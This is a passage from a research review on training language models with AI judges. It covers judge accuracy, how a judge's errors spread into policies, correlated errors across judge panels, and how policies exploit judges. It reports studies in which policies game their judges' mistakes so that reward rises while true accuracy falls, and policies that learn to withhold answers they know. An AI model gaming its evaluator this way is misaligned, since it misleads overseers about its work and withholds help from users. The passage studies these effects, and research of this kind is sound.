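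Judges trained on the weaker models' answers were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Retraining them on the stronger models' answers raised their accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. With DPO, retraining more than made up for the loss in all three judges, which suggests that outdated training data had caused it. With supervised fine-tuning, the two smaller judges recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Some of the remaining loss may occur because a better model's mistakes can be harder to see, as Song and colleagues found.

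In AI-feedback training, the policy keeps improving, so a judge can become outdated during a single run. Retraining the judge from scratch may not be necessary. When Singh and colleagues continued training three old judges on the stronger models' answers, two came within a point of a judge trained on those answers from the start, and the third remained 3.3 points behind.

Singh and colleagues found that the judges were less accurate on questions they had never seen than on training questions paired with new answers. This was true in 17 of 18 comparisons, with gaps of up to 10.2 points. They found similar patterns on a test covering 14 subjects, including law. This matters for a specialist judge because patients and clients will always bring questions that were not in the training set.

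### Why the results disagree

One explanation is that training can turn a judge into a narrow classifier. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four fine-tuned judges that were popular at the time, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On test data like its own training data, each judge did about as well as GPT-4 or, in one case, better. On pairs designed so that the worse answer looked more polished, they chose correctly only 17% to 47% of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 was right 64% to 77% of the time.

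Huang, Qu and colleagues then trained DeBERTa, a much simpler model that only classifies text, on the same data as one of the judges. It scored 81.3% on that judge's test, against the judge's 82.4%. Changing the instructions also made little difference to two of the fine-tuned judges, even when they were told to assess something specific such as factual accuracy. The judges had apparently learned to recognise the kinds of answers that won in their training data, and lost some of their ability to apply a different standard.

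These judges are old, and JudgePanel's consistent results across four tests suggest that newer training methods can produce less brittle ones. But the explanation fits RAGferee, which succeeded on one test and failed on another, and Singh and colleagues' judges, which struggled with unseen questions. It also fits Tao and Li's results, since their small judge labelled pairs from the same dataset it was trained on.

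The studies also compare small judges with different models. Tao and Li's judge beat a prompted GPT-4, and JudgePanel beat open models with 70 billion parameters. The Chinese law test compared its judges with some of the strongest commercial models of 2026. A small judge can improve a lot with training and still lose to a model that was much better to begin with.

The benefit of training probably also depends on what the judge has to learn. A few thousand examples can teach a model to notice when an answer goes beyond its source documents, because the model sees the evidence each time, but they are less likely to teach it thousands of statutes. In the Chinese law test, Qwen3 8B improved by four to seven points on understanding, analysis, decisions and writing after it learned to write legal verdicts, but fell by two points on legal knowledge. Qwen2.5 7B, however, gained more than seven points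 on the same knowledge questions, perhaps because it had more basic material left to learn.

Training on the law itself, rather than on comparisons, had nearly the opposite effect. LegalOne-8B, a model built for legal work, judged knowledge questions correctly 83.5% of the time, seven points above Qwen3 8B. On legal writing, it was right only 54.8% of the time, nearly 16 points below Qwen3 8B. A specialist judge needs both to know the law and to recognise a well-drafted document, and these seem to be partly separate abilities.

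A developer can use different judges for different pairs. Huang, Qu and colleagues used a fine-tuned judge for the pairs on which its confidence was high and sent the rest to GPT-4. The combination matched GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost. This method depends on the small judge having low confidence when it is wrong. If its training data doesn't include a change made to a statute last year, it may choose the answer that cites the old version with high confidence.

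## Which of a judge's errors the trained model takes on

When a judge prefers an answer that cites an outdated statute, it adds one wrong label to the dataset. The policy learns from tens of thousands of labels, so a single mistake may make no difference. A mistake that the judge repeats on every question about a recent change in the law is much harder for correct labels to outweigh.

### Random errors cost labels

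Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and the judge reverses each label with probability e, whatever the answers contain. The share of the judge's labels that favour A is then

(1 − e)·p + e·(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)·(p − 1/2).

As long as e is below one half, the judge still picks A more often than B, but by a smaller margin than people do. If people prefer A 70% of the time, a judge with e = 0.22 picks A about 61% of the time, and one with e = 0.373 about 55%. With enough labels, a reward model can still learn the right order from either judge.

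The errors do make each label less informative. The lead that training has to detect shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, while the random scatter in an average of n labels shrinks only with the square root of n. The number of labels needed therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2e)². In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the largest PaLM 2 judge matched human raters on 78.0% of pairs and the smallest on 62.7%. Counting every mismatch as an error gives 1 − 2e = 0.56 and 0.254, and

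(0.56 / 0.254)² ≈ 4.9.

By this arithmetic, 10,000 labels from the largest judge are about as useful as 49,000 from the smallest. If prompts were plentiful and the smallest judge cost less than a fifth as much per label, it would be better value.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for a known error rate e. Its bound on the gap between the policy and the best one scales as (1/(1 − 2e))·√(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. An error rate of e therefore again multiplies the number of labels needed for a given bound by 1/(1 − 2e)². The proof assumes a much simpler policy than a real language model.

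Experiments mostly agree that training tolerates random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomised a quarter of the labels in a preference dataset, and the resulting reward model stayed competitive with one trained on clean labels. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of rewards that accept or reject single answers. The counterpart of 1 − 2e there is

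J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

In one of those studies, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5 7B's score on the test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without the flips. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, although the formula predicts slower learning at worst.

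The figure of 4.9 assumes that the human label is always right and that the judge's errors don't depend on what is in the answers. Raters of such summaries often disagree, so some of the judge's "errors" are probably close calls. The second assumption matters more. A judge could be wrong on 90% of the pairs in one specialist field, which makes up a tenth of the data, and on 10% of the rest. It would agree with people on 82% of pairs overall, more than the largest PaLM 2 judge does. In the specialist field, however, 1 − 2e is −0.8, so the policy would learn the reverse of the right order, and more labels would only make the reversal more certain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about human raters whose circumstances push their choices in the same direction.

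Systematic errors do less harm when the policy can get around them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, using a checker whose mistakes they controlled. When it rejected correct answers that used a common mathematical format, the models dropped the format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. When it rejected every correct answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo model inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Wrongly accepting answers was more dangerous, because a policy can learn to exploit this kind of error. The paper notes that a policy has no such workaround if the checker rejects every answer in a whole field.

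### What one verdict teaches about other questions

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested which parts of a judge's opinion a policy applies to new questions. In 814 training runs, they taught Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer trivia questions from memory or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so a policy should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. Each run trained the policy on 750 questions from one of three public datasets and tested it on about 750 others.

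Yue and Vance used several kinds of grader to produce the rewards. They used an answer key and five judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which gave a probability that the answer was correct without seeing the reference answer. They also used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a much stronger judge, and in other runs a Qwen3.5 judge with 9 billion parameters was given the reference answer. Finally, they built graders with mistakes they put in by hand.

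A judge's errors on individual answers hardly affected the policy's answers to new questions. One artificial grader rewarded an arbitrary 35% of all possible wrong answers. After training, the grader would have rewarded about 84% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, so the policy had memorised many of the rewarded mistakes. On new questions the figure was about 35%, the rate expected by chance.

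Correct verdicts on single answers did not carry over much better. As a baseline, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each new question from the untrained policy and had it abstain on the questions where its samples agreed least, exactly as often as the trained policy it was compared with. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline on average. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the judge that saw the reference scored 1.0 above it, but neither lead was statistically significant.

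Training with the three best-informed graders changed between 1.5 and 2.0 answers per hundred from wrong to right, and between 1.1 and 1.5 from right to wrong. Some of this change also occurred when the reward came from the policy's own earlier answers, which contained no outside knowledge. After subtracting that effect, the graders' knowledge added 0.4 to 1.2 points, or about one corrected answer per hundred new questions.

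A reward can only favour an answer the policy already gives, and learning who directed one film doesn't help the policy name the director of another. Trivia is an extreme case of learning that doesn't carry over between questions. Whitehouse and colleagues' larger judges did improve a policy's results on new mathematics problems, presumably because a method that solves one problem can also work on the next.

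The trained model also took on the judge's preferred form of answer, since it can apply that form to any question. Training with a judge built on OLMo 2 led Llama to answer one dataset's questions in full sentences, which made its answers about twice as long. Llama then correctly answered a third of the questions it had previously got wrong, although the auditing model seems to have graded a few of those answers leniently.

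### Eleven rejections and a lost category

The judges' tendency to reject answers to certain kinds of question had a much larger effect. At the default threshold of 50%, the Qwen judge accepted most of the untrained policies' answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. When grading Llama, the Qwen judge then accepted only answers it gave a probability above 98%. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer only 96%.

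Llama's 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, and it answered 12 of them correctly. The judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. Yue and Vance then tested the trained policy on 270 other former states, such as Yugoslavia and South Vietnam. Llama had known 187 of the capitals before training, but afterwards it replied "I don't know" to 98% of those questions. It still answered 99% of the questions about present-day states.

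Some of the loss comes from the judge's strictness alone. If 83% of a policy's answers are right and the judge accepts 35% of all answers, it must reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83, or 58%, of the right ones, however much it knows. To control for this, Yue and Vance trained other policies with an answer key that also rejected right answers at random, until these policies abstained about as often as the judge-trained ones. On average, the policies trained with the answer key refused 50% of the questions about former-state capitals for Llama and 19% for Qwen. The policies trained by four judges at the strict threshold refused 89% to 98% for Llama and 53% to 82% for Qwen.

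In the most convincing test, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections into a fixed table, changed only the entries for the twelve former-state answers, and used the table in place of a judge during training.

| Of the twelve correct answers, how many the grader rejected | Known capitals Llama refused on new questions | Known capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
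| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of only two runs, and one of the Llama runs with no rejections still lost 54% of the capitals. But in both models, every run with all twelve answers rejected lost more capitals than any run with none rejected. The effect was even clearer with a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the capitals when the grader accepted the twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them.

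A policy can also treat two groups of questions more differently than its judge does. The OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with that judge, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones, so the gap grew from 38 to 84 percentage points. Qwen widened the gap less consistently, and it usually refused questions about former-state capitals less often than its judge would have rejected correct answers to them.

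The policies retained most of their knowledge of the capitals. When Yue and Vance prevented them from producing "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 95% of the former-state capitals it had refused to name, and Qwen for 90%. This damage is easier to repair than lost knowledge, but a user who asks about one of these capitals in the ordinary way still gets no answer.

The judge's lack of knowledge was only part of the cause. When Yue and Vance put the questions from one of the three datasets to the Qwen judge directly, it correctly answered 67% to 81% of those on which it had rejected a correct reply. A judge that saw the reference answer caused no losses at its normal threshold, but it did cause losses when they made it accept only 35% of answers. Llama then refused about 73% of the former-state capital questions. A well-informed judge helps largely because it can teach a policy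 to abstain without such a strict threshold.

### Why the usual measures miss the loss

A developer who monitored only the overall results would probably not notice the missing capitals, because the strict judges shifted the withheld answers towards some kinds of question without increasing their total. At the same abstention rate, policies trained by strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per hundred new questions, and policies trained with random rejections withheld 26.6.

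The loss can also begin at a threshold that seems sensible. When the threshold was set so that the Qwen judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama scored about as well as with the default threshold and gave only a third as many wrong answers. It also refused to give 42% of the former-state capitals it knew, although single runs ranged from 10% to 68%.

Yue and Vance found a second lost category among questions of the form "In what country is X?". On 2,569 fresh questions, Llama trained with the judge refused 83% of the country questions it had answered confidently and correctly before training. It refused 42% after training with equally strict random rejections, and 3% after training with the answer key. At the more lenient threshold, the judge's rejections no longer had a different effect from random ones, so this second loss seems to need a stricter judge than the first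 did.

An answer key can make the same kind of mistake. On one dataset, the key compared answers with short reference strings and rejected nearly 40% of the answers that were correct according to a later audit. It wrongly rejected answers to all kinds of questions, so the policies learned to refuse in general. Four of six Qwen runs ended up replying "I don't know" to everything. Even with that reply blocked, those four runs answered only 4% of new questions correctly, down from 26% before training.

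### The policy's own vote as the reward

If so little of a judge's knowledge carries over to new questions, a policy might learn as much from its own answers. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 of the policy's answers to each training question. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". This method needs no labels or judge, and its 24,000 short samples cost less than the 30,720 judge calls that one training run may need.

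The table shows the average score over both policies and all three datasets, leaving out runs that ended in refusing nearly everything.

| Source of the reward | Average score on new questions | Known former-state capitals refused by Qwen | By Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 70.1 | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.9 | 0% | 0% |
| The policy's own vote | 69.9 | 9% | 11% |
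| Qwen judge, default threshold | 66.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 50% of answers | 68.3 | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% of answers | 66.0 | 82% | 98% |

Policies trained on their own vote scored within 0.2 points of those trained on the answer key, and higher than those trained with a judge of similar size at any of the three thresholds. Of the better graders, Sonnet added 2.0 points over the policies' own vote, and the judge that saw the reference added 3.1 points on the four combinations of policy and dataset where Yue and Vance tested it. Neither caused the policies to lose any capitals at its normal threshold. For someone with access to a strong judge, a gain of two or three points may well justify using it, though a badly chosen threshold can lose much more.

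The vote failed in one of the six combinations, where Qwen scored 3.4 points below the answer key. Qwen was overconfident on that dataset. When 20 to 25 of its 32 samples agreed, the answer was right only 47% of the time, so the vote rewarded many answers that were more likely wrong than right. Requiring 27 matching samples solved the problem. A developer needs questions with known answers to find that threshold, and a hundred may be too few. With that many questions, estimates of how many samples had to match for Qwen to be right half the time ranged from 15 to 31.

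Yue and Vance also collected the votes only once, before training, which avoids a known danger. A policy that votes again as it learns may reinforce whatever it already favours. *Co-RL* (2026) proves, in a simplified model of such training, that a policy moves towards always giving the right answer if it gives that answer more than half the time, and towards never giving it if it does so less than half the time. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows that most rewards of this kind sharpen the preferences a model already has. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of that paper's runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

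Even so, a wrong majority vote does not always produce wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The policy's other wrong answers rarely matched the wrong majority, so they correctly received no reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests checking whether the reward errors share a component across whole batches of questions. The judges' rejections of the capitals of former states clearly shared one.

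### Beyond short answers

All these runs used short factual questions, policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a reward for admitting ignorance. In most AI-feedback training, a judge compares longer answers, and a policy that can't reply "I don't know" may respond to rejections differently, for example by giving vaguer answers. Yue and Vance tried to extend the test to open-ended requests, some harmless and some harmful. The judges' rejections of harmless answers did not concentrate on particular categories, so the researchers could not test the effect and trained no policy.

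Another 446 runs with three smaller models gave similar results, but the judges' patterns carried over more weakly. Whether policies keep their knowledge also depends on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge and no penalty, accuracy on new questions fell from 75% to 39%. Sonnet was one of the graders and also audited answers that the answer key rejected, which could favour the policies it trained. However, human annotators agreed with 93% of the audited verdicts, and the best-informed graders kept a small advantage when the answer key alone was used for scoring.

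### Why a panel of judges shares the blind spot

A majority vote among several judges should remove one judge's odd mistakes, but not the mistakes that most of them share. Yue and Vance combined five judges from different developers and made the majority as strict as the single judges. The panel distinguished right from wrong answers better than any of its members, but it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former-state answers. The Qwen and Llama policies trained with the panel refused 85% and 95%, respectively, of the capitals they had known. Yue and Vance also compared four of the judges. Of the correct answers that each one rejected, 76% to 88% were also rejected by at least two of the other three.

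The panel might have done better with a looser threshold. Yue and Vance calculated that it could then accept as many wrong answers as the single judges did at their 50% setting while rejecting only two to four of the twelve. They didn't train a policy with a looser threshold.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this for 130 models. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure removes the agreement expected by chance:

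κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, which gives an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

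More capable models had higher κ with models of similar ability from other developers. Harder questions explained little of the increase. Goel and colleagues warn that this could undermine panels of judges. Their evidence is correlational, and because it comes from multiple-choice tests, it doesn't show whether the models' shared mistakes would look the same in longer answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) independently found the same trend. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

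How much a panel loses in this way can be estimated from the average correlation φ between its members' errors. A panel of k judges is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the standard. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. By the same formula, no number of further judges with that correlation could bring the panel above 2.6. It was right on 72.0% of items, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Its best member alone scored 71.8%, and on another dataset the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

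*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that using judges from different model families did not make their errors independent when all the judges received the same prompt. But differences between models can still help when one trains the other. Goel and colleagues used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to label training data for models with 7 to 9 billion, on 15 language tasks. The larger models gained more on tasks where the two made different mistakes, though this relationship was much weaker, but still significant, after they controlled for differences in accuracy. Although this was ordinary training on labels, it suggests that a judge should be tested for mistakes it shares with the policy as well as for accuracy.

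Yue and Vance recommend that developers, before training with a judge, have it grade the answers that the untrained policy gives most consistently and count the rejections for each kind of question. The judges rejected 75% of consistent answers about former states, compared with 39% to 46% of consistent answers overall. The check needs no labels if the policy's consistent answers are mostly right, as about 90% of them were on these questions about well-known people and places. In a field the policy knows poorly, the judge may be right to reject them, and a developer would need someone who knows the field to tell which rejections are mistaken.

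## How far training exploits a judge's mistakes

A judge can accept bad answers as well as reject good ones, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding the bad answers that the judge accepts. After a few hundred steps, the policy may write many more of them, so its judge scores keep rising while its quality on the gold measure stays flat or falls.

Researchers disagree about what makes exploitation of a judge's mistakes worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". On that view, exploitation depends on the judge's lead over the policy, so the same judge could work for last year's model and fail for this year's. The other possibility is that exploitation depends on the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, however capable the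 policy is. In that case, whether the judge is stronger than the policy would be the wrong test for choosing one.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with models of the GPT-3 generation. Their gold measure was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one. As the policy drifted from its starting point, its gold score first rose and then fell, and a simple formula described the curve:

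R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d), where d = √KL.

KL is the same divergence as in the drift penalty. The constant a was nearly the same for every reward model, while b was smaller for the larger ones. The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero, at d = e^(a/b − 1), and its value there is b · d. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is 1.36, at d ≈ 2.7. If a larger reward model lowers b to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves out to d ≈ 4.5. In both cases, training past the peak lowers the gold score, which returns to its starting value at e times the peak distance.

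Both the number of labels and the size of the reward model mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. More data helped beyond that point, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure.

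A larger drift penalty does not reliably fix the problem either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping early, because the gold score at any given distance from the starting point was the same with or without the penalty. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalties when training their story-writing policies, and the smallest gave the best results. The gold rating peaked at 1122 Elo points with β = 0.002 and at only 357 with β = 0.1. The policy was presumably still learning something useful from the judge at that distance, so holding it back did more harm than good.

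### Which judges accept the most wrong answers

Gao and colleagues used reward models that output a number. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran a similar test with ordinary language models as judges. Wang trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The eight judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, received the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. They classified the final answer as correct or incorrect without reasoning first, and the reward was computed from the probabilities they gave to "Yes" and "No". Wang tested twelve combinations of policy and judge, running each two to four times without a drift penalty.

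Some judges are more lenient than others before training even starts, so Wang measured how much worse training made them. For each combination, the bar for acceptance was the score at which the judge passed 80% of the untrained policy's correct answers. If FPR is the share of wrong answers that clear this bar, and FPR₀ is that share before reinforcement learning, the fooled fraction is

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀).

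It is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. With the 0.5-billion policy and the 3-billion Qwen2.5 judge, FPR was 0.265 before training and averaged 0.86 over steps 101 to 150, so

h = (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265) = 0.595 / 0.735 ≈ 0.81.

On held-out problems, the judge accepted 57% of this policy's answers at the start of training and 91% at the end, while the share of answers that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

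The accepted mistakes were mostly ordinary, such as a wrong plan or an arithmetic slip. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted one solution in which every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The second column gives the chance that, before training, the judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

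| Judge | Ranked right above wrong | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 (33% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 74.0% | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84.4% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 88.5% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 76.2% | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84.2% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 75.9% | 0.99 | 2% |
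| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 82.9% | 0.85 | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less, but size was a poor guide across families. The fooled fraction levelled off at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 for judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the 7-billion OLMo judge did no better than a Qwen judge less than half its size. A judge's accuracy at separating right from wrong answers before training was a better guide, correlating at −0.69 with the fooled fraction over all twelve combinations. Accuracy still left much unexplained, since the policy exploited the 3-billion Qwen judge further than the 8-billion Llama judge, although the two started out about equally accurate. Wang also screened eight other measurements a developer could make before training, but on three new judges the best of them predicted the fooled fraction no better than accuracy did.

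No combination of judge and policy raised average accuracy on the held-back problems by more than four percentage points at any stage. The judges were only partly responsible for these small gains. When Wang rewarded the policies for correct answers instead, the larger one gained 5.4 points, and the smaller one gained 2.2, which could be chance. At least for the smaller policy, the experiment shows how far exploitation goes when training can improve little else. A policy with more to learn might improve for longer before it starts getting worse.

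### The judge's ability or its lead

A larger judge has both more ability and a longer lead over a given policy, so the table can't show which of the two protects it. Wang therefore also compared combinations in which the judge with the longer lead was the less able one. Lead here means the log-odds of the judge's ranking accuracy minus the log-odds of the policy's own accuracy, where the log-odds of p is ln(p / (1 − p)). For the 3-billion Qwen judge and the 0.5-billion policy, that is

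ln(0.844 / 0.156) − ln(0.33 / 0.67) ≈ 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40.

The lead is about 1.5 for the 7-billion-parameter judge and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. If the lead determined how quickly training exploits a judge, the 3-billion-parameter judge's fooled fraction should have passed 0.3 no sooner than the 7-billion judge's. Instead, it passed 0.3 after about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the 7-billion judge, and levelled off at 0.82, compared with 0.41. A second pair of judge-policy combinations, chosen in the same way, gave the same result.

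The fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's ranking accuracy and −0.30 with its lead, but the uncertainty on the difference extends to zero. This is evidence against the lead as the explanation, but twelve combinations are too few to establish that the judge's ability is what matters. Adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't help much, because with only two policies the lead is the judge's log-odds minus one of two constants, so accuracy and lead mostly rise and fall together.

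Qwen3 0.6B, which judged the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, was the only judge in the experiment smaller than its policy. Its fooled fraction reached 0.98, but the Qwen2.5 judge of the same size as that policy reached 0.97, which left almost no room for a worse result. Qwen3 0.6B was also only slightly weaker than the policy at this task, solving 58.5% of the problems to the policy's 61%.

Gao and colleagues ran a more direct test, keeping the judge fixed and comparing policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy had less to gain, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, and the gap between reward and gold score was almost the same for both. The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner, and they warn that two sizes are too few to reveal a trend.

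In Wang's experiment, the larger policy took slightly longer than the smaller one to exploit the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, the fooled fraction passed 0.3 at about the same time for both policies. It passed 0.5 sooner for the larger policy, but Wang gives this difference little weight because 0.5 is just above the level where the curves flatten.

The best evidence for the lead comes from Raychev and colleagues, who trained policies of four sizes with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before answering. The two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps. The 4-billion policy's gold ratings peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy's around step 130, and both then fell. But when the judge answered without reasoning first, the 8-billion policy kept improving until step 450. Raychev and colleagues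 suggest that a larger policy may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but if so, this depends on what kind of weaknesses the judge has. Even under the reasoning judge, the largest policy reached the highest peak, so a developer who could tell when to stop training would still have chosen it.

Kenton and colleagues studied a case that Wang's experiment mostly leaves out, in which the policy is clearly more capable than the judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that, overtook the judge early in training, and peaked at 72.6%. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. Training with a weaker judge therefore made the policy more accurate than the judge before exploitation of the judge's mistakes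 lowered its accuracy, although training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it sooner. This fits their view that the judge's lead over the policy matters, but it fits equally well with the view that the judge's own ability matters, because the change reduced both. They didn't train a weaker policy with the same judge, or the same policy with a judge stronger than that policy, either of which would have helped separate the two explanations.

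Their remedy was to help the judge instead of replacing it. In a debate, the policy also plays a critic, which reads the solution and argues against it before the judge decides. The critic earns more when the judge rejects the solution. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap to training on correct answers, and it stayed near that level instead of falling. For the weakened judge, giving the policy a chance to reply to the critic brought accuracy almost up to what the normal judge achieved with one critique. So a judge weaker than the policy can remain useful for longer if it gets to use some of the policy's own ability.

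In debate without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, and Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems, so slower training may explain some of the delay in exploitation.

### When the judge works out its own answer

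When a model judges its own answers, the judge is nominally no stronger than the policy. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3 4B answered GSM8K problems in a format that left it little room to reason, judged its own answers, and trained with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The acceptance rate did not inflate when Zhou used the correct answers in place of the model's verdicts, so self-judging caused the inflation, not DPO.

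The possible damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. The difference between the judge's pass rate and the policy's true accuracy is

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) · FPR − accuracy · FNR,

where FPR is again the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and FNR is the share of right answers it rejects. The difference can't exceed 1 − accuracy, which is 80 points for a policy that is right 20% of the time. When the model could reason before answering and got 84% right, the limit was 16 points and the measured difference was about 9. The judge was still accepting more than half of the wrong answers, but there were far fewer of them. The policies most at risk are therefore those working at the edge of what they can do.

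Larger judges helped somewhat, but not enough. Qwen3 14B, which took no part in the training, accepted 57% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. The original 4-billion-parameter judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful. But it accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. It could see the policy's answer both times. Zhou concludes that seeing an answer had been biasing the judge towards it.

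A simple argument explains why committing first works. If the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the policy's, and it accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Hence

FPR ≤ 1 − (the judge's own accuracy).

The judge solved 93% of these problems, so its false acceptances should stay below 7%, and they did. If a judge's false acceptances exceed the share of problems it fails to solve, the policy's answer must be influencing the judge's own.

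This result is weaker evidence against needing a stronger judge than it seems. The judge and policy had the same weights, but the judge could work through the problems and solved 93% of them, while the policy's restricted format held it to about 20%. In effect, committing to an answer first made the judge much stronger than the policy. If a developer's policy already reasons as well as it can, a judge with the same weights would have less of this advantage.

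Zhou also used the judge's independent answers as the training reward, this time hiding the policy's answer from the judge altogether. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy hardly changed. In this set-up, even rewarding the correct answers raised accuracy by only about three points.

Having a judge commit to its own solution first can also backfire when the judge can't do the task. Zhou tested judges on programming problems by having them choose among 16 programs written by Qwen3 1.7B, then compared how often each judge approved the program it chose with how often that program worked. Committing first widened the gap from 59 to 64 percentage points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, but narrowed it from 38 to 23 for one with 8 billion. In a specialist field where a judge answers only 40% of questions correctly, the limit on false acceptances is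 60%, which is too high to be useful, and the judge would also reject about 60% of correct answers. Many specialist answers, such as treatment plans, also have no single form to match.

### A few correct answers

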